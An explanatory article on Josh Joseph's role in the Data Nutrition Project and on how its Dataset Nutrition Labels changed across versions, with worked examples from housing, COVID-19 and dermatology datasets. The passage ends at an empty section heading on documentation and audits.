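# Josh Joseph and the Data Nutrition Project after the First Dataset Label

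## Joseph's role in the project and why the first label was redesigned

The Data Nutrition Project is an American nonprofit that makes Dataset Nutrition Labels, standard summaries of a dataset's contents, origins, suitable uses and known problems. They are modeled on the Nutrition Facts panel on food packaging. They are mainly for practitioners, the data scientists and engineers who choose a dataset and build an artificial intelligence (AI) system on it. The project dates its first label to 2018, its second to 2020 and its third to 2022. Josh Joseph, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote the papers on the first and second labels and has since left the project.

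### Found data

A machine-learning model is a program that picks up statistical patterns from examples, called training data. To predict whether applicants will repay a mortgage, a practitioner might collect records of past loans and their outcomes and train a model to match them. Because the model bases its predictions on past outcomes, any prejudice in the old decisions can pass into the new ones. Software that makes or informs decisions in this way, often about people, is called an automated decision-making system. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the first label, cited gender bias in machine translation and a skin-shade bias in facial recognition that came from unrepresentative data.

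Developers tend to find such faults only after they have released a model, learned that it treats some group badly and gone back to the data. By then they have wasted work, and the model may already have done harm. Holland and colleagues wanted practitioners to examine the data before training, and ran an anonymous online survey to find out how many did. Of the respondents, 47% reported doing some analysis before building a model, but 74% worked in organisations without explicit best practices for it, and 59% relied mainly on experience and on teaching themselves from sources such as tutorials and blogs. These percentages are only a rough guide because, as Holland and colleagues acknowledged, the survey had a small reach and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in the private sector.

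Inspecting data is harder when it comes from strangers. In Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project*, Kasia Chmielinski, who leads the project, described searching the internet for a list of American surnames for an experiment and having no good way to judge whether or how to use what turned up. Data obtained this way is called "found data". In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, first presented at a workshop in 2020, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022) observed that documentation for found data is often missing, incomplete, or written in the conventions of a specialist field, which confuses outsiders. They added that there is no global standard for checking a dataset's quality, and that technology companies often put fast release above everything else.

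"Datasheets for Datasets", which appeared in 2018 shortly before the first label, proposed that the creators of a dataset document it by answering a long written questionnaire about its origin, main characteristics, possible biases, strengths, weaknesses and suggested uses. The idea came from computer hardware, where datasheets are standard. Holland and colleagues called their label complementary to datasheets. They intended it to be quick to read and partly automated, and anyone could make one, whereas a datasheet depends on the dataset's creators.

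### Joseph's part in the project

The project came out of Assembly, a program of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort*, twenty-one people took part that year. They began in January with two weeks of design and team building, took a course on the ethics of AI, and then had twelve weeks to build something. Sarah Holland, Ahmed Hosny, Sarah Newman, Joseph and Chmielinski, who wrote the first label paper, all belonged to that cohort. Chmielinski says the team came up with the food-label idea while snacking on leftovers and had a prototype and a paper ready within four months.

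Joseph came to the group from finance. According to his biography in the Berkman Klein Center's *2018 Assembly Fellowship*, he had worked in machine learning for more than a decade, earned a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from MIT, co-founded a fully automated trading company, and conducted technical reviews of over a hundred hedge funds that used AI or machine learning.

Joseph is the fourth of five authors on the May 2018 draft of the first paper, which lists his affiliation as 33x.ai. A later book-chapter version by Holland, Hosny and colleagues, also titled *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, lists him at MIT's Quest for Intelligence, a research initiative on natural and artificial intelligence, as does the second label paper, where he is fourth of seven authors. The 2018 draft lists Holland, Hosny and Chmielinski as equal contributors, but not Newman or Joseph. Joseph's background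 would have suited the statistical parts of the first label, but the sources do not separate his contribution from that of his co-authors.

Joseph took part in the Berkman Klein Center's Assembly program twice, which explains why the second label paper, from 2020, already describes him as a former fellow, while the center's announcement of his present appointment mentions his part in the 2021 program. For 2021, the center took no new applicants and invited earlier projects back. Its *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (2021) lists Joseph on the returning Data Nutrition Project team.

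By 2022 Joseph had moved to an oversight role. In its credits for an award that year, Ars Electronica's *The Data Nutrition Project* lists him on the board of directors, not the working team, and a tax filing reproduced by Civic Intelligence lists him as the nonprofit's part-time, unpaid treasurer. A copy of the Data Nutrition Project website that includes a 2024 publication lists him among the "Alums", under "AI Research", but it is unclear exactly when he left. He is not an author of the project's 2024 report on CLeAR, a framework for AI documentation, or of the 2025 study of labels for dermatology data. He is now Chief AI Scientist at the Berkman Klein Center, where his responsibilities include measuring and controlling the agency of AI systems.

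### The first label and its limits

Research on food labels encouraged Holland and colleagues. In one survey, more than 80% of American consumers said they looked at the Nutrition Facts panel when deciding what to buy or eat. In another, about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of what they read there. Both findings rely on shoppers' own reports about a label that Congress made compulsory in 1990. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft had developed a closer precedent, a "privacy nutrition label" that no law required. In user tests, people found information in it faster and more accurately than in other formats. This is good evidence that the label helps people find information, but it doesn't show whether they act differently afterwards.

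The first label consisted of separate modules, and whoever made a label could choose the ones that suited the data. Only the Metadata module was compulsory. The prototype had seven modules, which Holland and colleagues rated by how much manual work they needed and how much of the underlying data they exposed.

| Module | Contents | Manual effort | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, dates, share of missing cells | High | Low |
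| Provenance | Source, author contacts, version history | High | Low |
| Variables | A description of each column | High | Medium |
| Statistics | Summary figures for each column | Low | Medium |
| Pair Plots | Charts of how two chosen columns relate | Low | High |
| Probabilistic Model | Synthetic data from an inferred statistical model | Medium | High |
| Ground Truth Correlations | Comparison with an outside dataset, such as the census | Medium | High |

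According to the ratings, a company with confidential data could publish the first two modules at little risk, but these contain the least information about what the data look like. The more revealing modules could, in theory, let an adversary reconstruct an approximation of the dataset. Holland and colleagues nevertheless hoped that a label might one day stand in for data that their owner could not release, so that outsiders could examine an AI system's data without seeing them. They described this as a distant possibility.

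They used Dollars for Docs for the prototype, a database that the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica compiled from federal records. It covers payments from drug and medical-device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The sample label covers 500 rows and 18 columns. The Statistics module shows that the drug Xarelto accounts for 200 of the rows and Aciphex for one. The median payment is $14 and the mean is about $134, because a few large payments pull up the average. A reader can use the Pair Plots module to compare the recipient's state with the amount paid and find high totals in California and New York. Holland and colleagues expected a specialist to adjust for population before interpreting those totals.

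The two most ambitious modules did more than summarize the data. One of them, the Probabilistic Model module, used BayesDB, MIT software that infers how a table's columns depend on one another and can then generate artificial records with the same structure. The team used it to estimate how payments for a drug with few rows would probably be distributed across the states. They rated only this module as highly subjective, because the result depends on which queries the label's maker runs.

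The Ground Truth Correlations module was meant to catch proxies, which are variables that stand in for other variables. For example, a model without data on race can still sort people by race if it has their zip codes and neighbourhoods are segregated. The module matched the payments to 2010 census figures by zip code and computed the Pearson correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Payments had a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative one with rural zip codes. Because both results describe places, they do not show the race of the doctors who received the money.

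"Ground truth" here means reference data that the user treats as accurate and objective. Holland and colleagues recognised that if the reference data are themselves faulty, the comparison can be useless or even harmful. For instance, a census that undercounted some group could hide a real link to that group or suggest a false one. They proposed labelling the reference datasets too, with room for comments from the community. These labels would help a reader judge the benchmark, but somebody would still have to know what was wrong with it.

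They admitted other limits. The prototype handled only tables, and the team restricted its work to datasets of fewer than 10,000 rows, so they did not know whether the approach would work for other kinds and sizes of data. Some labels would need a subject expert, for example to identify a column of zip codes with an unusual name that software could not interpret. A label might also never prompt a practitioner to look for proxies for race that are less familiar than zip code. The layout still needed testing with users.

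The prototype label left much of the work of finding problems in the data to its reader. For example, the Metadata module gives a date range of more than two years, but the Statistics module shows that 495 of the 500 rows have 2014 as their program year and the other five have no year. Anyone hoping to study change over time with that sample would need to know this, but the information is in one of many lines in a table and isn't marked as a problem.

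### What users said

After the launch, the team asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts, product managers and others for feedback. Chmielinski and colleagues reported three main complaints, but not how many people they consulted or how often each complaint came up. The complaints are therefore best read as the team's reasons for a redesign, not as findings about practitioners in general.

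Users objected that a single static label cannot be relevant to everyone, because people can build many different systems on the same data. For example, the Dollars for Docs sample is heavily tilted towards Xarelto, which would badly impair a model meant to compare spending across drugs but would hardly matter to somebody studying how Xarelto's makers spread their payments among the states. Whether a feature of the data counts as a defect depends on the use case, meaning the practitioner's practical purpose for the data, and the first label had no place to specify a use case.

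Another complaint was that many data scientists wanted to do the "right thing" about problems in their data but lacked the time, expertise or tools to identify them. People who volunteer their views to a project like this probably care more than most, so their good intentions may not be typical. The lack of time is easier to believe, and it counts against the first label's design, which depended on further investigation. Holland and colleagues had described its modules as flags for the "what" and left specialists to work out the "why".

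Users also said that they choose data by starting from a business or research question and looking for problems that would affect their answer, rather than browsing a general description to see what might be interesting. The first label started from the dataset and showed everyone the same facts in the same order.

The team therefore rebuilt the label around intended use. In the second label, a practitioner selects a use case and sees alerts about known problems relevant to it. Chmielinski compared the change to food packaging that warns of gluten or allergens in addition to listing the ingredients. The new version concentrated on written, qualitative information and explored little of the statistical information that had filled most of the first prototype. Chmielinski and colleagues counted this among the redesign's challenges and expected to bring quantitative modules back in a later version.

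## How the second label ties warnings to the intended use of a dataset

The second label is an interactive web page with three panes: Overview, Use Cases & Alerts, and Dataset Info. It opens on the Overview pane.

### The three panes

The Overview pane holds a short description of the dataset, a list of use cases, a count of alerts and a set of badges. The badges are icons that answer nine standard questions, which the project's FAQ lists. Five are yes-or-no questions: whether the data have had a quality review, have had an ethical review, contain information about people, contain information about subpopulations, and include individual-level records. The other four cover the licence (commercial or non-commercial), the type of funding, how often the data change, and whether they come from one source or several. A "yes" for quality review doesn't show who did the review or what they checked,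 and readers who want more detail have to turn to the Dataset Info pane.

In the Use Cases & Alerts pane, the practitioner first selects a use case and then a prediction, which Chmielinski and colleagues define as the mathematical method or strategy for addressing the use case. The project's FAQ gives the example "Identify diagnosis in lesion images", from a 2018 collection of skin-lesion images. The choice of prediction matters because people can address the same use case through different statistical tasks. To help a clinic decide which patients to see first, a developer might train a model to name each diagnosis, or only to separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Vague diagnoses in the records would ruin the first model but might hardly affect the second.

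After the practitioner makes both choices, the pane shows the alerts for that combination, along with "FYIs", which are plain pieces of information. The software generates most FYIs from the answers in the Dataset Info pane. Alerts take more work because whoever makes the label has to identify each problem, describe any mitigation and link the alert to the predictions it affects.

The Dataset Info pane describes the dataset under five headings: description, composition, provenance, collection and management. Chmielinski and colleagues took many of its questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and modified them using other frameworks and feedback from, among others, the Department of Education and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The datasheet questionnaire already asks creators to name tasks for which nobody should use the dataset, to describe anything in its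 composition or collection that might lead to unfair treatment, and to suggest what a future user could do about it. But a datasheet's reader has to work out which answers matter for the intended use, so the second label's novelty is that its maker has already done this for the listed uses.

### Colours and harm tags

Each alert has a colour on a three-point scale that shows whether there is a known way to deal with the issue, regardless of how serious the issue is.

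| Colour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No known mitigation | Missing data |
| Yellow | Known mitigation | A usage restriction, which the practitioner can obey |
| Green | No mitigation needed | An FYI that a practitioner may find useful |

A case study of the project, *Dataset Nutrition Label*, describes the three categories slightly differently, as alerts that a practitioner can, cannot or might be able to mitigate. The table follows the project's own paper and FAQ.

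The red example is debatable. Statisticians often fill gaps in data with estimates (imputation), and sometimes that is good enough. Missing data belong under red only in the strict sense that no technique recovers the true values. The yellow example has a different weakness, because a practitioner can deal with a licence restriction by obeying it, but other people may not obey it. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) found that many datasets come with a request for non-commercial research use only, which their creators cannot enforce once third parties hold the data. After the creators of MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face images, took it down, people continued to download copies from elsewhere. Yellow means that a conscientious reader has a remedy, but the risk may remain if others ignore the restriction.

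Readers could also easily mistake the scale for a measure of severity. Red might mark a few missing values in a column that the practitioner will never use, and yellow might mark a serious distortion that can be fixed. Other labels use the same colours to rank severity. *The Influence of Packaging Color on Consumer Perceptions of Healthfulness* covers research on a traffic-light scheme for food that used red for unhealthy, amber for moderately healthy and green for healthy. German shoppers asked to pick healthy products chose better with it than with shades of blue. *Improving consumer understanding of pesticide toxicity labels* reports an experiment that used green, yellow and red for low, medium and high toxicity. Because the dataset label takes its name and central analogy from food packaging, readers may assume its colours also rank severity.

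Chmielinski and colleagues do not address this confusion or report a test of how practitioners read the colours. The project comes closest to a reply in its FAQ, where it says that no dataset is perfect and that alerts exist to make practitioners aware of issues, which they can then address "as they see fit". On that view, an alert of any colour is a prompt to think, and readers must judge its importance themselves. This is consistent, but readers have to do more interpretation than a traffic light usually requires. The third label uses a different scale, described by Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* as green for "safe", yellow for "risky" and grey for "unknown".

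Alerts can also have tags under the heading "Potentials for Harm". Some alerts, such as those about licences, are general. Others concern particular groups, for instance when a dataset has individual records that include race or gender, and the tags show which communities or domains are concerned. The project hopes that anyone building models that affect people will pay special attention to these tags. The colour scale doesn't show consequences, and the tags partly make up for this by identifying who might be harmed. They don't rank the harms or explain how they would occur.

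### The New York housing label

One of the first datasets to get a second-generation label covers New York City's rent-stabilised apartments, whose rent increases are limited by law. According to the Furman Center's *Understanding Different Segments of New York City's Rent-Stabilized Housing Stock*, about 40% of the city's rental homes are rent-stabilised. The Data Nutrition Project's label, *TaxBills NYC Dataset (joined.csv)*, explains that the dataset was created because official information on rent stabilisation came only as borough totals, which revealed little about specific buildings. Property tax bills, however, are public and include surcharges for rent stabilisation. As Whong recounts in *Liberating Data from NYC Property Tax Bills*, the programmer John Krauss realised that he could get counts for individual buildings by collecting every bill for apartment buildings with more than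 six units and extracting the figures.

The label's Overview pane lists six use cases, all phrased as questions:

- How many rent-stabilised units does a particular building have?
- Has a building lost rent-stabilised units?
- Is there a pattern of deregulation in a building?
- Is there such a pattern for a specific landlord?
- Where might landlords be abusing tax abatements?
- Where is gentrification happening?

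The badges show that the dataset has had a quality review but no ethical review, contains individual-level data, and is not about people. A count below the description shows four alerts. One concerns provenance and has the tag "misrepresentation". Two concern collection, with the tags "socioeconomic bias" and "inaccurate prediction", and one concerns composition, with the tag "racial bias".

A dataset can be correctly marked as not about people and still need an alert for racial bias, because here the rows describe buildings but the conclusions affect the people who live in them. If a city used the data to decide where to send housing inspectors, an error that was more common in some neighbourhoods would affect the tenants there. The harm tags are useful because a reader who looked only at the badge might assume that the data could not hurt anyone.

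Suppose a practitioner wants to estimate the number of rent-stabilised units in the city, the example from Chmielinski's Consumer Reports article. The practitioner opens the Use Cases & Alerts pane, selects a use case about unit counts, and then selects the number of units as the thing to predict. The pane now shows an alert that some of the counts are estimates, not exact values. The label includes instructions for identifying the estimates, so the practitioner can remove them before building the model. Chmielinski does not give the alert's colour, but under the project's rule it should be yellow because the issue has a known mitigation. It is probably the alert with the "inaccurate prediction" tag.

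Removing the estimates also causes problems. Adding up the remaining counts would give a total that was too low. A model trained on the remaining buildings would be reliable for the whole city only if the buildings with estimates resembled the rest, and they may not. Whong mentions ProPublica's reporting on landlords who failed to report on rent stabilisation but still received the accompanying tax break. If the estimates were concentrated in such buildings, deleting them would remove many of the cases that somebody investigating tax abatements most wanted to find. Keeping the estimates could mislead somebody checking whether a building had lost units, because comparing an exact count from one year with an estimate from the next could show a loss that never happened.

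### Why the project judges data by use

The label's design rests on an argument about bias. Chmielinski and colleagues describe automated decision-making systems as "opinionated", because developers train them to favour some outcomes over others. Each choice, from the business purpose to the dataset to the training process, pushes the system further towards an intended result. They conclude that removing all bias is neither realistic nor desirable, and that developers should try to understand and manage it to limit the harm caused by the system's decisions.

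The argument depends on a broad meaning of "bias". In this sense, a lender's model has to be biased toward applicants who are likely to repay, or it would be useless. Most people who object to biased AI mean something narrower, such as a model that rejects creditworthy applicants because of their race. The usefulness of the first kind of bias does not make the second unavoidable, let alone desirable. But it does imply that nobody can tell whether a bias in the data is harmful without knowing what the system is for, and that is enough to support the label's design.

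Some wrongs don't depend on how a dataset is used. If somebody collected photographs of people without their consent, those people have a complaint whatever anyone later builds. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* treats the distribution of a dataset as a source of ethical harm when it impedes accountability or violates the autonomy of the people in the data. A label that showed only warnings specific to a use could miss these problems. The second label leaves some room for them in the ethical-review badge and the general questions of the Dataset Info pane, though a hurried practitioner may skip both and go straight to the alerts.

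### Uses and problems that nobody listed

Organising warnings by use creates a new weakness, because someone has to think of the uses. If a practitioner's purpose is not listed, the label has no alerts about harms specific to it. The practitioner might then pick the nearest listed use and see warnings meant for a different purpose, or take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

Even a listed use case can leave out the user's purpose. A tenants' group that wants to offer legal help and an investor looking for buildings where rents are about to rise could both ask where gentrification is happening. They would select the same use case and could select the same prediction, so they would see the same alerts, although the risks to tenants would be quite different.

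The project replies in its FAQ that the use cases cover the most common known or intended uses and are not exhaustive, and it recommends that practitioners with other purposes consult subject-matter experts. This is sound advice, but lack of time and expertise was one of the complaints that prompted the redesign. Chmielinski and colleagues are franker in the paper's statement on broader impact. They concede that uses the label does not address may cause harm, and that some harms emerge only with time and so may be addressed only in later versions of the work. They would also consider it a failure if a label missed harms from the uses it lists. The project later widened the categories. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* describes a third-generation housing label that includes high-risk uses as well as intended ones, which at least lets a label's maker warn against a use that the publisher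 never wanted.

The data can change too. THE CITY (2023), a New York news outlet, reported a sustained drop since 2020 in the number of rent-stabilised units on tax bills. The state housing agency suspected that any omissions came from the way the city's finance department handled the data, while the department said the bills only reflect the data the agency sends. Late registrations can also change the figures. The agency had raised its statewide count of regulated units for 2021 from 927,000 to 959,000 after more landlords registered. Anyone who added these later bills to the housing dataset to find which buildings had lost units might mistake missing records for lost apartments, and a label made in 2020 could not have included an alert about this problem.

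Chmielinski and colleagues anticipated the general problem and offered two partial answers. Each label has a date so that readers can judge how current it is, and much of its content should stay valid as long as the dataset's use cases and structure stay the same. The tax bills are a hard case for the second answer because the numbers could become less trustworthy while the columns stayed the same. The date mainly helps readers who already have some reason to suspect that things have changed.

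### Written warnings in place of statistics

Replacing most of the first label's statistics with written information had practical advantages beyond what users asked for. A written alert can describe a collection of medical images as easily as it can describe a table, the only format the first prototype handled. Written information also goes out of date more slowly. One of the new labels covered state-level COVID-19 data, which changed constantly. Any averages or charts would soon have been outdated, but a warning about how states collected their figures could stay useful for longer.

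The reader loses a sense of scale. A practitioner who sees a warning that some unit counts are estimates cannot tell from it alone whether they make up 1% of the buildings or 40%, or whether they cluster in one borough, and needs to know both before deciding whether to delete them. The number of alerts in the Overview pane is no substitute, since four alerts might describe trivial problems or fatal ones, and a closely examined dataset may well have more alerts than one that nobody has looked at. This is awkward for a label that the project hopes people will use to compare datasets.

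Putting statistics next to the relevant alerts would help with this, but the project has been slow to bring back quantitative modules as planned. In November 2025, Li, Chmielinski and colleagues still described quantitative summaries, such as charts of how the data are distributed, as part of "ongoing efforts".

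## How labels are made with the people who publish datasets

### Who supplies what

One person rarely knows enough to make a label. The dataset publisher, the person or body that collects, owns or releases the data, knows how the records came about. Subject experts know how people are likely to use the data and whom that could hurt. The Data Nutrition Project asks the questions and turns the answers into use cases, predictions and alerts. According to the project's FAQ, whoever creates a label is responsible for this content, and for the 2020 prototypes the team developed it with dataset owners and experts.

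One of the skin-image collections that the project labelled shows how much a label depends on what the publisher discloses. Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021), in *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, describe 33,126 images from 2,056 patients, including 584 images of melanoma. They disclose that a clerical error added 425 exact duplicates, which they kept so that the data would match what entrants in a public competition had received. An outsider could find the duplicates by comparing files, but could not tell from the images that doctors had never biopsied 94% of the lesions, and had mostly classed them as benign because experts agreed or because nothing malignant developed over at least six months.

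Experts can recognise which of these facts matter. Rotemberg and colleagues mention that most patients in the Vienna programme, one source of the images, have fair skin. A dermatologist would see a risk for patients with dark skin that a data scientist might miss. Li and colleagues cite research in which leading skin-lesion models did significantly worse on patients with darker skin, probably because the training data included too few of them.

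### The three collaborations of 2020

In the second label paper, Chmielinski and colleagues, including Joseph, named three collaborations, including one with the COVID Tracking Project at *The Atlantic*, which published pandemic figures for each US state. The team illustrated the paper with the label for this dataset. It was a demanding first case because the data were so new that nobody had years of experience with how people might misuse them.

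Another was with JustFix.nyc, a nonprofit that builds technology for tenants, on evictions and housing complaints in New York City. It is unclear how this work relates to the New York label on rent-stabilised apartments. That label shows that a dataset can have more than one publisher. The city issued the tax bills and John Krauss extracted the apartment counts from them, so city officials could best explain how a figure got onto a bill, and Krauss how his program read it.

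The remaining collaboration was with the Imaging Informatics Group at Memorial Sloan Kettering, on image sets that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released in 2018 and 2020. The publishers were also experts, since dermatologists had helped to assemble the images and knew how clinics would use them. Combining the two roles saves time, but a separate expert might question choices that the publishers take for granted. The publishers also did not know everything first-hand, because the 2020 images came from six centres on three continents, each with its own equipment and rules for choosing patients.

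### Data that change and data that outsiders cannot see

Chmielinski and colleagues listed changing datasets as one obstacle, and their answer was to date the labels and give them lasting content. This approach suits the 2020 melanoma images because Rotemberg and colleagues left even the known duplicates in place and promised to record any later changes on the download page.

LAION-5B, an enormous list of links to web images with accompanying text, is a poor fit for this kind of label. Developers have used it to train models that handle both pictures and words, and Li and colleagues mention it among the datasets that have a label. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links pointed to illegal content. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and later released a revised version. A label for the original would need checking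 against the new version, and a reader could not learn why from the label's date. Because the dataset consists of links, the pictures can also change while the list stays the same.

Proprietary data were the other obstacle. The team had used open datasets for its prototypes because they were easier to work with. To label a company's private data in the same way, the project would need the company to give it access. Chmielinski and colleagues said only that they were considering automated frameworks for generating labels. In principle, a company could run such software privately and publish only the label. The Data Nutrition Project has since advertised on its website that it also works with owners of proprietary datasets to build "certified" labels, which requires the owner to trust one outside organisation with the data, rather than the public.

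Automation has become more practical since 2020, at least for datasets with public documentation. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 systems could use a dataset's research paper to fill in Croissant, a standard machine-readable form for describing datasets. Human annotators checked first drafts by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 83.4% of their ratings were "fully correct". The 24 systems did worst on long answers about responsible use, which require piecing together information from across a paper.

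Better models may close that gap, but they can't extract information the publisher never wrote down. In the 102 papers the annotators checked, 35.6% of the fields on responsible use had no documented answer, compared with 11.9% of the basic descriptive fields. Fewer than a quarter of all 602 papers covered data missed during collection. Software can draft much of a label from a good paper, but someone still has to ask the publisher about the rest.

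### The third label and the Label Maker

Joseph's documented work on the label ends with the second version. He is not named on the third version, the Label Maker or the study of SLICE-3D, a large collection of skin images.

Consumer Reports describes the third label as a web page with four panes. "About the Label" runs across the top and "Metadata" down the left. On the right, a "Use Case Matrix" covers intended and high-risk uses, and "Inference Risks" below it covers limitations that could distort what people conclude from the data. The label also explains how the publisher cleaned and managed the data. In a 2024 TED talk, which VoiceTube transcribed, Chmielinski showed a simplified version that indicates at the top how complete the label is. This helps readers distinguish a dataset with few known problems from one with an incomplete label.

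For the second label, the project did most of the assembly itself and invited others to read its method or get in touch. Chmielinski and colleagues planned an online form for 2021, but Consumer Reports still listed a test version of the Label Maker as due in early 2023. The tool builds a label from answers to standard questions about the dataset, including its ownership, licensing, collection, ethical review, intended uses and known risks. Li and colleagues counted about 60 questions, while Data x Direction counted 51 in a blog post, *Data Tools*. Some questions depend on earlier answers, which may explain part of the difference.

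The Label Maker lets a publisher start a label without waiting for the project's staff. It also moves much of the judgement to whoever fills in the form. A question about known risks is easy to answer badly, because the person may not know of any or may prefer not to mention them.

### The SLICE-3D label

Li and colleagues published the fullest account of the newer process in November 2025. SLICE-3D contains over 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centres, cropped from three-dimensional whole-body photographs of patients. The images are meant to resemble smartphone photos, whereas earlier ISIC collections used dermoscopy, in which a doctor photographs the lesion through a magnifying instrument. ISIC based its 2024 competition on SLICE-3D and asked entrants to build models that distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The competition drew over 13,000 entrants and 79,000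 submissions, so a flaw in the data could have affected many models.

The team answered the Label Maker's questions using the published description of the dataset, information on the competition website Kaggle, and correspondence with the curators. Two board-certified dermatologists with research experience in clinical AI then reviewed the draft in remote working sessions. The team revised the label until it incorporated all their feedback, and the Data Nutrition Project gave final approval before publication. Li and colleagues report no new analysis of the images, so the label depends heavily on what the curators had recorded or could explain.

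They found several risks:

- The dataset has no record of patients' skin tone.
- Benign lesions greatly outnumber malignant ones.
- Some rare diagnoses, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, are missing.
- The images have low resolution, even compared with modern smartphone photos.
- The data may contain hidden proxies or under-represent some populations.

Because benign lesions far outnumber malignant ones, a model can have high accuracy without detecting any cancers. In the 2020 collection, melanomas made up 1.8% of the images, so a model that called every lesion benign would have been right about 98% of the time. A practitioner who knows about the imbalance can choose a measure that penalises missed cancers more heavily.

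Li and colleagues consider the images suitable for training triage models, which use photographs taken without a dermatoscope to help decide which patients need attention first. They advise against using the data to diagnose rare kinds of lesion, and against deploying the resulting models on people with darker skin. The second warning is hard to follow because a clinic that uses a triage model may see patients of every skin colour. The model's developer would also need a dataset other than SLICE-3D to measure how accuracy varies with skin tone.

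People who label a dataset after it has been collected can only report such a gap. In the TED talk, Chmielinski argued that people who know they will have to label a dataset think beforehand about what goes into it, much as a cook who promises a gluten-free sandwich has to think about the bread. The centres might have recorded skin tone if they had expected a question about it. This may be the strongest reason to involve publishers early, though doing so doesn't help with the many datasets that already exist.

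The SLICE-3D label uses a colour scale of safe, risky and unknown. The "unknown" category is an improvement, because a reader of the second label could easily take a missing alert as good news when nobody had checked. But green, for "safe", is a stronger claim than it was on the second label, because it is now a judgement about risk and could be wrong for a use that the label's makers had not considered.

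The common format also makes it easier to compare datasets. A practitioner comparing the labels for SLICE-3D and the 2020 melanoma images can see that the 2020 images suit tools for dermatologists who use dermoscopy, while SLICE-3D suits triage from patients' own photographs. Without the labels, a newcomer might assume that the larger set was better, since both come from the same collaboration and concern the same disease.

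Li and colleagues acknowledge that making a label requires access to metadata, manual effort and expert review, which some publishers may not be able to provide. The process is also partly subjective, so different people might produce different labels for the same data. The study cannot show how much those labels would differ, because it describes only one team's label for SLICE-3D. It also did not compare practitioners who had the label with others who did not, and Li and colleagues write that the label's direct effect on dataset selection and model performance "remains underexplored". Their case study shows that the process can produce a specific and critical label for a large medical dataset, but it gives no evidence that anyone chose better data or built a better model as a result.

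### Too many datasets, too few experts

The project faced the same difficulties in its work for the United Nations' Humanitarian Data Exchange, a platform where organisations share data about crises. The project's *Quality Measures for Humanitarian Data* describes a tension between usefulness and scale as the most common challenge in making datasets transparent. Written context helps users, but it takes time from experts whom humanitarian organisations can rarely spare, and waiting for them could delay the release of urgent data.

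The team therefore prototyped a score that shows how much information about a dataset is available, without grading what the information reveals. Software could easily calculate such a score. But a publisher could score well by thoroughly documenting terrible data, so users would still have to read the answers.

The problem is much larger outside the humanitarian sector. Arda and colleagues report over 500,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, with more than 32,000 added a month in 2025. That is too many for experts, such as the two dermatologists, to review individually. Expert-reviewed labels are more realistic for a small number of influential datasets, and the project seems to agree, since it plans a library of labels for "high-impact" training data.

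### Publishers describing their own data

Publishers have reasons to present their data favourably. Researchers want others to use and cite their datasets, companies want customers, and both may fear blame for flaws they disclose. The project warned in its humanitarian work that some quality measures could discourage publishers from being fully open, or from sharing data at all.

Yet some flaws come to light only if publishers disclose them. The project's website lists a collaboration with Microsoft Research on ASL Citizen, a dataset of 83,399 videos of people signing in American Sign Language, but does not describe the work. In Microsoft Research's separate datasheet, *ASL Citizen*, the dataset's creators acknowledge that they recruited signers largely through their own networks in the Deaf community and ended up with a disproportionate number of women. A viewer might notice the imbalance,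 but only the creators could explain how they had found the participants.

The same datasheet shows why an outside reader is useful. According to one answer, a file contains demographic information on each signer, such as gender. According to another, the creators do not release individual demographics, for privacy reasons. The contradiction is probably an innocent mistake, and a reviewer could catch it without watching any of the videos.

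Chmielinski and colleagues also worried that somebody might deliberately use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known issues, making it look more responsible than it is. They considered this impossible with the second label but possible with future versions. They did not explain the difference, but it is probably that the project had made the early labels itself. The Label Maker weakens that protection by letting publishers answer questions about their own data.

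The project's approval provides some outside check on publishers' answers. A reviewer can question blank or vague answers and spot contradictions, and a subject expert can notice when something important is missing, such as skin tone in a collection of skin images. But reviewers who see only the answers could miss a problem that a publisher hides consistently. It is also unclear how strict approval is. Li and colleagues do not explain what the project checked, and a copy of its website that includes a 2024 publication describes the process for validating labels as still being refined.

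Approval of the SLICE-3D label was not independent either. The study's authors include two members of the project, Matthew Taylor and Chmielinski, and Veronica Rotemberg, who leads ISIC's working group on AI. Li and colleagues do not say whether the two expert reviewers had ties to the dataset. The label's frank warnings make a charge of ethics-washing implausible here, but the same arrangement would protect much less against a publisher with something to hide.

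Certified labels for proprietary data need stronger safeguards because outsiders cannot check them against the data. If the dataset's owner pays for certification, the project also has a financial reason to avoid a harsh verdict. The third-party validators that the project recommended for humanitarian data could help here too, provided they could inspect the data and did not depend on the publisher for income.

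## How documentation is supposed to make developers accountable and support audits

The Data Nutrition Project has made two arguments for documenting datasets. In the second label paper, Joseph and his co-authors argued that practitioners could choose better data, or handle the same data more carefully, if they knew about its problems before training a model. His former colleagues later made the explicit case for audits. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) calls documentation "a lever that enables accountability", especially where laws, voluntary standards or social expectations require evaluators or auditors to review it. Its thirteen authors include researchers from IBM, Microsoft and Hugging Face as well as members of the project.

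In both arguments, somebody records the facts about a dataset and somebody else reads them. A developer then changes course, for example by switching to other data, or an auditor finds a fault and the developer faces consequences for it. Mozilla, whose foundation funded some of the project's work on auditing, includes this last step in its definition of audits as evaluations "with an expectation for accountability". Chmielinski and colleagues also hope that writing documentation will make publishers reflect on their own choices, which could improve the data even if nobody else read the documentation.

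### Recording the facts

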